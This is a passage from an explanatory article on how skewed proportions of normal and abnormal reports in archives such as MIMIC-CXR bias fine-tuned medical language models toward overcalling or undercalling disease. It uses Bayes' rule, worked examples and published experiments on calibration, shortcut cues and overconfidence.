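# Diagnostic bias from skewed clinical reports in fine-tuned medical language models

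## What are these models, and how do clinical reports come to be skewed?

Medical language models are computer programs that read and write clinical text; some also take in images such as chest X-rays. Developers usually make them by training a general-purpose model further on medical text, often reports that doctors wrote about real patients. A model can learn from these reports how to recognise pneumonia, as intended, but it can also learn how common pneumonia was among the patients in the collection. That rate may be badly wrong for the clinic where the model is used. A model trained mostly on reports of disease may diagnose disease too readily among patients who are mostly well. Training on mostly normal reports can have the opposite effect.

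### From a base model to a specialised one

A language model predicts text by computing a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a passage, picking one, and repeating. Developers first train it on a very large general collection of text. A general-purpose model used as the starting point for further training is called a base model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and a base model fine-tuned on medical text is called a specialised model. Developers usually specialise a model in one of three ways, which they often combine.

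Continued pretraining continues to train a model to predict text, but on new text. Selivanov, Rogov and colleagues (2023), in *Medical image captioning via generative pretrained transformers*, trained a GPT-3 model to predict the next word in reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public archive of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Automatic Summarization of Radiology Reports through Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, used continued pretraining as an intermediate stage. They trained their model first on more than 90 billion tokens, mostly clinical notes, then on 13 million tokens of MIMIC-CXR reports with stretches blanked out for it to restore, and finally on 0.3 million tokens of a specific task. The diagnoses are not labeled in the middle stage, but they are words in the text, so the model learns their frequencies too.

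Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of questions and example answers. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning on sets of such pairs as the most common way to make a medical model. The sets can be small. *DocTalk* (2026), for example, uses 500 pairs, which its developers drew from hospital records and had experts check.

The third route is to train on an archive of reports, with a defined input and target for each example. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026) paired 2,000 MIMIC-CXR reports with lists of the diseases in them. In *SemEnrich*, Gulluk and Gevaert (2026) gave their models a chest X-ray as input and the radiologist's written observations as the target. The mix of diagnoses in the archive is therefore also the mix of correct answers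 during training.

Many developers save computing power by fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA). As *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026) explains, this method freezes the base model's weights and adds small trainable matrices beside them. A weight matrix W with d rows and k columns becomes W + BA, where the trainable matrices are B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is small. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, there are 65,536 trainable numbers beside 16.8 million frozen ones, or about 0.4%. The percentage is close to this in practice. *DocTalk* reports about 0.36% of all parameters, and *Beyond Fluency* (2026), which adapts the medical model MedGemma-4B to spine MRI, reports 0.47%. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) also uses rank 8, on a general model with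 12 billion parameters.

Training a small share of a model's parameters can change its behaviour a great deal. In the radiation oncology work, a LLaMA-2 model with adapters scored 0.531 on a measure of word overlap with clinicians' treatment plans, compared with 0.075 for the same model without adapters.

### What a radiology report contains

A radiology report typically has four sections: comparison, indication, findings and impression (Katic, Pavlovski and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Semi-Structured Representations of Radiology Reports*). The findings describe what the radiologist saw in the image, and the impression is a short conclusion. Gulluk and Gevaert reproduce a chest report with seven sentences of findings. Six describe normal results (no effusion, no nodules, a normal heart), and one notes calcification in the wall of the aorta. The impression is atherosclerosis of the aorta with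 no acute abnormality.

The impression can be based on more than the image. Radiologists at the Boston hospital have the reason for the examination and the patient's earlier scans available while they dictate (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*).

Developers use models for several tasks with these texts. Lyu and colleagues' model writes the impression from the findings, and Wei and colleagues' model lists the diseases a report mentions. The model in *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) judges whether a report's conclusion agrees with its findings. Morgado, Valdeira and colleagues have models extract pressure measurements from reports on the coronary arteries (*Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values*, 2026). Image-and-text models write the findings directly from the image.

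Some of these tasks are much more open to bias than others. Extracting a measurement requires little interpretation, because the report either contains it or doesn't. But a faint shadow on an X-ray may fit two diagnoses equally well, and the model can then favor the one that was more common in its training data.

### Terms for describing the error

Suppose a clinic X-rays 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia and 900 are healthy. A model diagnoses pneumonia in 90 of the sick patients and 90 of the healthy ones.

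| Term | Meaning | In this clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix | The proportions of normal findings and of each diagnosis in a set of patients or reports | 90% normal, 10% pneumonia |
| Prevalence | The share of patients in a given setting who have a condition | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |
| Sensitivity | The share of diseased cases called diseased | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| Specificity | The share of healthy cases called healthy | 810 of 900, or 90% |
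| Positive predictive value | The share of positive calls that are correct | 90 of 180, or 50% |
| Overcalling | Naming disease that is absent | The 90 healthy patients with a pneumonia diagnosis |
| Undercalling | Missing disease that is present | The 10 pneumonia patients with a clean result |
| Diagnostic bias | A systematic tendency to name some diagnoses more, or less, often than the evidence in the cases warrants | Month after month, about 180 calls of pneumonia on films that support about 100 |

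Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is where the model is used. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 90% of positive calls would be correct on a ward where half the patients have pneumonia, but only about 8% would be correct in a screening programme where 1% have it.

Any model will miss some disease and report some that isn't there, but a lean towards one of these errors suggests a bias. *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), a test of how models handle contradictory clinical evidence, found an example of undercalling, in which nearly all the models recognised healthy cases substantially better than diseased ones. *SUP-MIMIC* interprets this as a bias towards healthy answers. Bias may be part of the cause, but the same kind of gap would appear if the diseased cases were simply harder to recognise.

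Sensitivity and specificity can also be misleading when the reference labels come from another model. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) shows that at high prevalence, the cases a labelling model misses distort the measured specificity of the system being tested. For example, in a set of 900 diseased and 100 healthy cases, a labeller might wrongly mark 90 of the diseased cases as healthy. The "healthy" group would then have 190 members. A perfect diagnostic system would call 90 of them diseased, so its specificity would appear to be 53%.

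Demographic bias is a separate problem, in which a model treats groups of patients differently. Maslenkova and colleagues looked for differences by ethnicity, gender and age in opioid prescribing, and *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examines the problem in image-and-text models. A diagnostic bias, in the sense used in the table, can produce the same errors in every group.

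### The case mix of MIMIC-CXR

MIMIC-CXR is one of the archives developers use most. To build it, Johnson and colleagues identified every patient who had a chest X-ray in the hospital's emergency department between 2011 and 2016. They then collected all of those patients' chest X-rays from the same years, including those taken elsewhere in the hospital. The archive contains 227,835 reports on 65,379 patients, or about three and a half per patient.

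The same group labeled the reports with two rule-based programs and published the label counts in Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. One report can have several labels.

| Label | Present (reports) | Present | Explicitly denied | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 75,163 | 33.0% | – | – |
| Support devices (tubes, lines, pacemakers) | 65,637 | 28.8% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
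| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 53,188 | 23.3% | 11.9% | 2.3% |
| Lung opacity | 50,916 | 22.3% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Atelectasis (partial lung collapse) | 45,088 | 19.8% | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 39,094 | 17.2% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Edema (fluid in the lung) | 26,455 | 11.6% | 11.1% | 5.2% |
| Pneumonia | 15,769 | 6.9% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| Consolidation | 10,487 | 4.6% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
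| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 9,317 | 4.1% | 18.6% | 0.4% |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 7,004 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Lung lesion | 6,129 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Fracture | 3,768 | 1.7% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Other pleural disease | 1,961 | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Only a third of the reports have no findings. Some diseases appear much more often than others, and some are mentioned most often to rule them out. For example, radiologists ruled out pneumothorax more than four times as often as they reported it.

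The "no finding" figure is itself uncertain. When a radiologist checked 687 reports by hand, only 38% of the program's "no finding" labels were correct. This positive predictive value is low mostly because the check deliberately oversampled disease and included just 30 normal reports. The published rates imply that the program correctly applied the label to 26 of those 30 reports and wrongly applied it to 42 of the other 657. At the same error rates, about 87% of the labels would be correct in a set where a third of the reports were normal.

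### Why an archive differs from a clinic

Referral is the most obvious reason for the skew. Hospitals, especially specialist ones, receive patients whom someone has already judged to be ill. More than a quarter of MIMIC-CXR reports mention a support device, which would be unusual among a family doctor's patients, and a third of the images come from portable machines. Morgado and colleagues used 1,342 reports from the cardiology department of a tertiary hospital in Lisbon, which takes referrals from other hospitals. All the patients had undergone an invasive examination of the coronary arteries. The Temple University archive of EEG recordings also has an excess of abnormal ones.

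Researchers then choose which of the hospital's records to use, and this choice can change the case mix as much as the referral did. *RTEX*, which presents a system for ranking and describing X-ray examinations, kept only MIMIC-CXR examinations with exactly two images and drew one per patient. In this sample, 68% of examinations were normal, about double the share in the full archive. A likely reason is that patients must be able to stand for a standard pair of front and side views, and keeping one examination per patient removes the repeated films of people with long hospital stays.

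Some filters select directly for disease. For *RadSEM* (2026), a method of scoring reports, researchers sampled 3,000 reports from a tertiary hospital and kept the 2,448 that contained at least three abnormal statements and one normal one. They did this because their test needed several abnormalities to alter. The same filter would remove every healthy patient from a training set. Katic and colleagues did remove the healthy patients from OpenI, a chest X-ray collection from Indiana, before training. They dropped 1,391 of its 3,955 reports because the annotators had marked them "normal".

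Published cases add another source of skew. Maslenkova and colleagues assembled a medical corpus of 89 billion tokens, nearly all of it journal articles, abstracts and preprints. When such literature describes individual patients, it tends to be because something about them was rare or instructive, so an unremarkable chest X-ray is rarely the subject of a case report.

Normal reports also differ from abnormal ones in form. Johnson and colleagues note that the Boston radiologists work from standard templates, and one sample impression is a single sentence ruling out any acute process. Gulluk and Gevaert observe that clinicians describe abnormalities in detail and often leave out normal observations as uninformative. Disease can therefore fill more of the text than its share of patients would suggest. The normal sentences that do appear repeat one another. *Addressing Data Bias Problems for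 Chest X-ray Image Report Generation* (2019) counts 8,022 distinct sentences in the Indiana collection, of which 6,290 occur fewer than three times, and many abnormal sentences occur only once.

The skew depends on whether one counts patients or sentences. After Katic and colleagues discarded every normal report, about 68% of the remaining sentences still named no disease. The training examples in that set are all sick patients for a model that learns to name each patient's diagnosis, but mostly normal statements for a model that learns to write the sentences. The use of "normal" also varies. The 2019 paper describes most images in the Indiana collection as normal, whereas the annotators tagged about 35% of the reports as normal.

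### Skew in both directions

Not every archive is skewed towards disease. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, mapped the labels of six public chest X-ray archives onto one vocabulary, which makes the share of each label roughly comparable across archives.

| Archive | No finding | Pleural effusion | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
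| CheXpert | 11% | 43% | 3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 33% | 24% | 8% |
| PadChest | 33% | 6% | 5% |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 54% | 12% | 1% |
| VinDr-PCXR (children) | 66% | not labelled | 12% |
| VinDr-CXR | 70% | 4% | 4% |

A model that learned these frequencies would predict fluid around the lung in more than four out of ten patients if trained on CheXpert, and in one out of twenty-five if trained on VinDr-CXR. The figures vary slightly with the images chosen. For example, *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph* reports "no finding" at 8.85% in its CheXpert training set.

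Pooling archives does not remove the problem. *CXR-LLaVA*, an image-and-text model, drew on 592,580 X-rays from several archives, so the overall case mix depended on how many images each archive supplied. Only MIMIC-CXR came with free-text reports, so every example of how to write one came from a single Boston hospital.

The direction of the bias can also depend on whether a model is asked to write a full report or answer direct questions. *ReportQA* (2026) tests image-and-text models with the image withheld, so their output reflects only prior expectations. Models that wrote a full report marked most clinical findings as absent, but answers to direct questions about particular findings leaned mildly towards disease. The paper attributes this difference to the training data, in which full reports consist largely of negative and routine statements while questions centre on abnormalities. The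 results are consistent with models having learned the case mix of their training data, but the comparison does not isolate that effect, because a question that names a lesion also hints that one may be present.

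## How does fine-tuning turn a skewed case mix into a diagnostic tendency?

During fine-tuning, a model processes a few reports at a time. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the words in those reports slightly more probable. Over thousands of reports, these adjustments add up to a learned frequency for each diagnosis, even though the model is never given disease frequencies directly.

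### How next-token training teaches a frequency

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. Language models normally use cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is zero if that probability was 1 and about 4.6 if it was 0.01.

Suppose 100 training reports describe the same faint shadow at the base of a lung in the same words. In 80 of them the radiologist concludes that the patient has pneumonia, and in 20 that the lungs are normal. The model has no way to tell the two groups apart, so it must give all 100 the same probability of pneumonia, q. Its average loss is

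−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

This comes to 0.69 when q is 0.5 and 0.93 when q is 0.99. It is lowest, at 0.50, when q is 0.8, the share of pneumonia among these reports.

In a real archive the findings vary, so the model can lower its loss further by varying its predicted probability of pneumonia with the findings. For each set of findings, the best probability is the share of training patients with those findings who had pneumonia. That share depends on how characteristic the findings are of pneumonia and on how common pneumonia was in the archive. Only the first is useful elsewhere, but the loss does not separate them.

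Experiments outside medicine show that ordinary fine-tuning can teach frequencies from single examples. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 language models to produce random numbers from a named distribution. One version of the training used ordinary cross-entropy loss, and each example contained a single number drawn from the distribution. The examples did not include the target probabilities, just as training on clinical reports provides individual diagnoses but no prevalence figures. The typical error still fell by a factor of two to four on kinds of distribution that were absent from training. However, the prompts named the distribution, whereas a report archive does not state its case mix. The models were also far off target before this training, so their outputs do not automatically match a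 distribution closely.

A case mix may be one of the first things a model learns. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Conditional Language Learning with Context*, explain why with a simple decomposition. If every document x in a collection has some property c, such as being about medicine, then

log p(x) = log p(x | c) + log p(c)

Raising p(c) makes every document in the collection more probable at once, while improving p(x | c) takes longer because the model has to learn the particulars of individual documents. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on 18 medical textbooks, the loss on the first few tokens of a text changed markedly, falling on the textbooks and rising on ordinary web pages. This happened because the model now gave medical words a higher probability before it had any context.

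They then repeated the training, but began each document with a sentence saying that the text came from a medical textbook, and excluded that sentence from the loss. The shift almost disappeared, though the model learned the later parts of the documents equally well. A random string of characters worked much the same way, because the model learned to predict medical text after it. A model may likewise link the case mix it learns to the prompt format used in fine-tuning, so that the case mix affects its answers less when the prompt is worded differently.

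The parallel is inexact, because every document in that collection was about medicine, whereas only some reports in a skewed archive record the presence of disease. But a model predicting the first tokens of a text has little context to guide it, so it relies most on prior expectations there. An ambiguous X-ray similarly gives the model little evidence.

### Bayes' rule and the factor of 36

Bayes' rule gives the size of the error. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability of disease divided by the probability of health. A probability of 80% is odds of 4, and a probability of 10% is odds of 1/9. The rule is

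odds of disease given the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds of disease before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is in a patient who has the disease than in one who doesn't. The odds of disease before seeing the evidence come from the disease's prevalence.

Suppose 80% of the training reports describe disease, and 10% of the clinic's patients have it. If each diagnosis looks the same in both places, the likelihood ratios are the same too, and only the prevalence differs. This is prior shift, which some researchers call label shift. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes the same separation for clinical risk scores, with one term for the evidence, which stays fixed across populations, and another for the prevalence. The model's odds are therefore too high by

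(0.8/0.2) / (0.1/0.9) = 36

Suppose a patient's findings have a likelihood ratio of 0.25, meaning they are four times as likely in a healthy person as in a sick one. The model multiplies 0.25 by 4 and gets odds of 1, or a 50% chance of disease. The correct calculation for the clinic is 0.25 × 1/9, which gives odds of 0.028, or a 2.7% chance.

The model's answer is correct for the archive, where half the patients with these findings were ill. A developer who tests the model on held-out reports from the same hospital will find it well calibrated and see no evidence of bias.

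The odds are 36 times too high for every patient, but the effect on the probability depends on the strength of the evidence.

| Likelihood ratio of the findings | Model's probability of disease | Right probability at the clinic | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.8% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 2.7% | 47 |
| 1 | 80% | 10% | 70 |
| 1.5 | 85.7% | 14.3% | 71 |
| 9 | 97.3% | 50% | 47 |
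| 100 | 99.8% | 91.7% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 99.98% | 99.1% | 1 |

Strong evidence overrides the prior. If a film shows a large, unmistakable pneumothorax, the model's estimate is practically the same as the correct one, and the two are nearly the same for a plainly clear film. The error is largest at a likelihood ratio of 1.5, where the findings provide almost no evidence either way. In that case the model is about 86% sure of the disease, but only one in seven such patients has it.

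If the model names a disease whenever its probability exceeds 50%, it will do so at any likelihood ratio above 0.25, although the threshold at the clinic should be 9. Every healthy patient whose findings have a likelihood ratio between those values gets a false diagnosis that a correct prior would have prevented.

A clinic may reasonably want a lower threshold, because a missed pneumonia can do more harm than a false alarm. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) separates the ratio of harms from the ratio of prevalences, which makes the effect of unequal harms easy to calculate. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the right threshold drops from 9 to 1. The model's threshold drops by the same factor, from 0.25 to about 0.03, so it is still 36 times too low.

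By the same arithmetic, the model underdiagnoses disease when it is underrepresented in the training reports. If 10% of the training reports describe disease and 80% of the patients on a ward have it, the model's odds of disease are 36 times too low. Findings with a likelihood ratio of 4 should then give a 94% chance of disease, but the model's estimate is 31%.

### Free text in place of a list of labels

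The calculation so far treats diagnosis as a choice between two labels. But a radiologist can report pneumonia in many ways, such as "consolidation, likely infectious" or "findings consistent with pneumonia". These phrases begin with different tokens, so no single token's probability gives the probability of the diagnosis. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that amount to the same diagnosis.

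*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect these totals to match the training data as well. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on texts that mean pneumonia, in cases where only 60% of the reports conclude pneumonia. It could lower its loss by making all those texts slightly less probable. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model's confidence in its most probable group of answers is calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They also argue, with partial proofs, that training will find the adjustment if it is easy to learn. It is easy to learn only if the model can predict which group its answer will fall into before it writes the first token.

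Their experiments sampled 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question and grouped them by meaning. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Of three versions of Mistral-7B, the base and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the one that had also gone through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Models were also poorly calibrated on the mathematics questions when they reasoned at length before answering.

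Fine-tuning on reports uses the same cross-entropy loss, though none of these questions required a diagnosis. If the result carries over, a specialised model will learn how often pneumonia appears in its training reports, whatever words it uses for the condition.

Reinforcement learning differs because rewarding correct answers pushes a model to give the most common diagnosis every time, rather than match its frequency in the data. In the earlier example of 100 identical descriptions, 80 of which end in pneumonia, a model that names pneumonia 80% of the time is right in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a model that always names pneumonia is right in 80%. Models whose training ends with reinforcement learning, such as Wei and colleagues' model, could therefore name common diagnoses more often than they occur in their training data.

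How the software chooses words also affects how many patients get the diagnosis. Suppose 100 patients at the clinic have findings with a likelihood ratio of 1, so ten of them are ill, and the model gives each an 80% chance of disease. About 80 patients get the diagnosis if the software samples answers according to the model's probabilities, and all 100 get it if the software always takes the most probable answer.

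An early choice can also have a growing effect over a long report, because a model that writes the findings first will base its impression partly on its own words. If the prior leads the model to write "opacity" in the findings for an ambiguous film, the impression follows from a stated abnormality, and the report no longer shows the original uncertainty.

### Shortcuts from diagnoses that occur together

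A skewed archive can also distort what the model treats as evidence. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an image-and-text model on MIMIC-CXR, first on 100,000 reports that another model had rewritten as step-by-step reasoning, then with reinforcement learning on about 227,000 cases. In one test case, the model wrongly reported a pneumothorax and cited a chest drain when asked for its evidence.

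Doctors insert chest drains to remove air or fluid from around the lung, so patients with a drain have often had a pneumothorax. But the drain stays in place for a while after the lung has re-expanded, so a patient being treated with one may no longer have a pneumothorax. Myronenko and colleagues think the error probably reflects how often the two occur together in the training data. The one original report they reproduce fits this explanation because it mentions both a chest drain and a small pneumothorax, but it is a single case, and the paper does not count how often the two appear together. The drain is also the easier cue for the model to recognise. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, is 93 for support devices and 57 for pneumothorax. However, the evidence given in a model's answer may not be what determined that answer.

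In terms of Bayes' rule, the error is in the likelihood ratio, because the model treats a drain as stronger evidence of pneumothorax than it is for the patient at hand. Changing the share of pneumothorax cases in the archive would not remove the error as long as drains and pneumothorax still occurred together. The shortcut could even make the model miss pneumothorax at a clinic where no patient has a drain, because the cue it relies on would be absent.

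Such shortcuts can keep a model from learning to use better evidence. According to *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024), language models can learn which things appear together faster than they learn the facts that connect them. Once the shortcut has brought the loss close to zero, further training changes the model little.

A shortcut can also outweigh the learned label frequency. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned one copy of a small Llama model on product reviews, about 20% of them negative, and another on a version with 50% negative reviews. Both models then classified film reviews. The second model labelled more of them negative, as one would expect if it had learned the label frequencies, and its accuracy was 58%, compared with 77% for the first. But the first model also leaned towards "negative",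 whereas label frequency alone would have made it lean towards "positive". Krishna and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate length with negativity, since the negative product reviews were longer than the positive ones. Abnormal radiology reports also tend to be more detailed than normal ones, so a text model could learn the same association from them.

### Overconfidence after fine-tuning

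Fine-tuning can also make a model overconfident in its answers, whichever diagnosis they favour. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, traced part of this overconfidence to training material the model already knew. They sorted training questions by whether the model could answer them before fine-tuning, then built equal-sized training sets with different proportions of each. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions rose. The pattern held for several models of up to 13 billion parameters and for a set of medical examination questions.

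The training curves suggest how it happens. When Llama3-8B trained on science questions it could already answer, its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. Eventually its average confidence was above 85% even on the questions it got wrong. When it trained on questions it could not already answer, confidence and accuracy rose together.

This seems to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning preserves calibration fairly well. A likely explanation is the size of the training sets. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that the loss is near its minimum on new cases of the same kind. With a few thousand examples, as in Wang and colleagues' science questions, a model can instead lower its training loss by giving each answer it has seen a probability close to 1. The 80% optimum applies only while the model cannot tell the 100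 reports apart. If it memorises an incidental detail of each one, it can assign probabilities of 0 and 1 and reach a loss of zero.

Radiology archives probably contain much known material, since base models were trained on medical text and many normal reports follow a template. Wang and colleagues did not vary the case mix, though, so their result is not evidence that models learn prevalence. It shows overconfidence, a separate fault that can amplify the bias from a skewed case mix. Suppose overconfidence squares the model's odds. For a patient with uninformative findings, the skewed archive leads the model to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Squaring raises them to 16 to 1, or 94%, when the correct probability is still 10%.

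Removing the known material does not reliably help. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of it, calibration improved on one set of questions and worsened on another. Training on facts that are new to a model can also make it lose facts it had before, and so produce more false statements, as *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) describes.

### When a disease looks different in the clinic

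The factor of 36 depends on the assumption that each diagnosis looks the same in the archive and in the clinic. Sicker patients are referred to hospitals, which skews the archive and also makes this assumption doubtful. Pneumonia is often more advanced in a hospital than at a family doctor's clinic, and the X-ray is often less clear. Many hospital patients without pneumonia have other abnormalities, while most of those at the clinic are healthy.

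These differences change the likelihood ratio. Suppose a faint shadow appears in 20% of the hospital's pneumonia patients and also in 20% of its other patients, because many other conditions can cause one. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a model trained on the hospital's archive, where 80% of cases are pneumonia, gives a probability of 80%. At the clinic, suppose the shadow appears in 40% of pneumonia patients but only 4% of other patients. The likelihood ratio is then 10, and if 10% of the clinic's patients have pneumonia, the correct probability is 53%.

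The model still overcalls, but by much less than expected from prior shift. Dividing its odds by 36, the correction implied by the case mix, would lower the probability to 10% and make the model undercall. With different numbers, the error could just as easily be larger than predicted. A lean towards disease at a new site is therefore weak evidence about the case mix unless the comparison also holds the appearance of the disease constant.

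Imbalance in the training data can damage the evidence term. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) studies linear classifiers on artificial data in very high dimensions. Noise from the many examples of the common class dominates the weights that should identify the rare one. The classifier then recognises the rare class poorly, in addition to assigning it too low a prior probability. If something similar happens in language models, the conditions most likely to be affected are the rarest in an archive, such as fracture in MIMIC-CXR.

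### Does the ability to recognise disease survive?

A skewed prior is a much milder problem than a lost ability, because the model still has the information needed for the right answer. In 2024, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues tested the difference in image classifiers. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, they took classifiers that could recognise many kinds of object and fine-tuned them on images from only some of those classes, about half by default, and accuracy on the other classes collapsed.

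Mai and colleagues then looked for the source of the damage. These classifiers first turn an image into a list of numbers, its features, and then use them to compute a score for each class. They tested the features alone by assigning each image to the class whose average features were closest. On this test, the fine-tuned models did better than the originals, even on the classes missing from fine-tuning. The models could also still tell the missing classes apart when they had to choose only among those. But scores for the fine-tuning classes had risen so far above the rest that the models assigned most images from the missing classes to fine-tuning classes.

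Adding the same constant to the scores of all the missing classes restored much of the lost accuracy, as expected if that explanation is right.

| Benchmark | Classes | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With the constant added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S (drawings, sketches and other renditions) | Missing | 23.8% | 3.5% | 47.6% |
| | Fine-tuned | 23.5% | 81.3% | 73.6% |
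| VTAB (varied image sets) | Missing | 57.4% | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| | Fine-tuned | 59.3% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Office-Home (household and office objects) | Missing | 65.5% | 22.4% | 66.9% |
| | Fine-tuned | 61.8% | 88.3% | 79.1% |

The constant in the table is a best case because Mai and colleagues chose it using the test data. Constants they estimated without those data gave lower overall accuracy on all three benchmarks.

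Adding a constant to a score is the same as multiplying the odds, so the result closely resembles the tilt in the worked example. It is an extreme case, though, because the missing classes had no training examples at all. Bayes' rule would put their odds at zero, whereas a skewed archive usually contains at least some of each diagnosis. The result may also apply less well to language models. The features survived reliably under plain gradient descent, but adaptive optimisers such as Adam could seriously damage them unless the learning rate was small. Developers usually train language models with a variant of Adam, as Myronenko and colleagues did.

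Later work on language models partly supports this account. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To check whether the model had lost the original facts, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained it on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100%. The model could not have learned those answers from the retraining, so it must have kept them.

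A language model can therefore retain knowledge even when its answers have become almost useless. But Zheng and colleagues recovered that knowledge by further training, and their experiment does not show that the damage was a uniform bias towards certain answers. *RBCorr* (2026) comes closer to showing such a bias. It estimates a language model's preference for particular answer labels from 100 examples and subtracts it. Accuracy improved, most of all in smaller models, so the preference had kept the models from showing some of their ability. However, the method is applied to models that are already trained, and it does not trace the preference to the label frequencies in their training data.

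## What happens when the share of normal and abnormal reports in training is changed?

No published experiment appears to have isolated the effect of changing the share of normal reports used to train a language model on clinical reports. The most direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one base model on the same number of reports, changing only the share from normal patients, and then count false findings in healthy patients and missed findings in sick ones. Researchers do offer the case mix as an explanation for such errors. *HalluCXR* (2026), for example, calls a surplus of abnormal training reports the likely cause of false findings on normal X-rays, but it tested finished models and did not vary their training data.

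The published experiments change the text of the reports, mostly by adding or removing sentences, rather than the share of normal and abnormal patients. *Replace and Report* (2023) points out that even a set with equal numbers of normal and abnormal patients consists mostly of normal statements.

One experiment raised the share of normal reports in training. *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic* (2025) describes a model that matches X-rays to existing reports. In one test, the model had to find a single normal report among 2,999 abnormal ones. A version trained only on MIMIC-CXR ranked the normal report 68th. After the developers added a private collection in which more than half the reports were normal, the model could pick it out. The higher share of normal reports may explain the improvement, but the new reports also came from a different source and made the training set larger.

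The standard split of MIMIC-CXR into training and test sets also happens to change the mix of normal and abnormal reports. *Pragmatic Radiology Report Generation* (2023) counts "no finding" in 41.3% of the training reports and 19.8% of the test reports. The training figure is higher than the 33% given earlier for the whole archive, probably because the paper counts a report once for each of its images. The odds of a normal report are almost three times as high in training as in testing, so a model that learned the training mix exactly would lean towards normal on the test set.

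### Removing the normal sentences from chest X-ray reports

In *Learning Visual-Semantic Embeddings for Reporting Abnormal Findings on Chest X-rays*, Ni, Hsu and colleagues (2020) came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained the same network on the same 26,946 MIMIC-CXR examinations, once with the complete reports and once with only the abnormal sentences, which a separate classifier had picked out. The network is older and much smaller than current language models. A labelling program checked the network's output for 14 diseases, and the scores below are averages across those diseases.

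| Training text | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reports | 0.145 | 0.135 |
| Complete reports, with separate components for writing normal and abnormal sentences | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| Abnormal sentences only | 0.261 | 0.157 |
| Abnormal sentences only, in shuffled order | 0.172 | 0.117 |

Removing the normal sentences improved both sensitivity and positive predictive value. A simple shift in the prior should raise the first and lower the second, because the model would name diseases on weaker evidence. The averaging may explain why both rose. Ni and colleagues note that the baseline models missed many of the diseases entirely. Each of those counts as zero in both averages, so a model that begins to name a few more diseases can raise both scores.

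Shuffling the text lowered positive predictive value by 0.089, even though the patients and findings stayed the same. Removing normal sentences raised it by 0.116, so the layout of the text can matter nearly as much as the balance of its content.

Every patient in both training sets had at least one abnormality, so the sets differed in the content and length of their reports but not in their case mix. The experiment cannot separate the effect of content from that of length. The test patients were all abnormal too, so the results do not show how often the second model would report disease in a healthy person. In one example, both models missed a probable pneumonia. The model trained on complete reports wrote that there was no evidence of pneumonia, and the other wrote twice that the lung volumes were low.

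### A CT model trained on positive findings only

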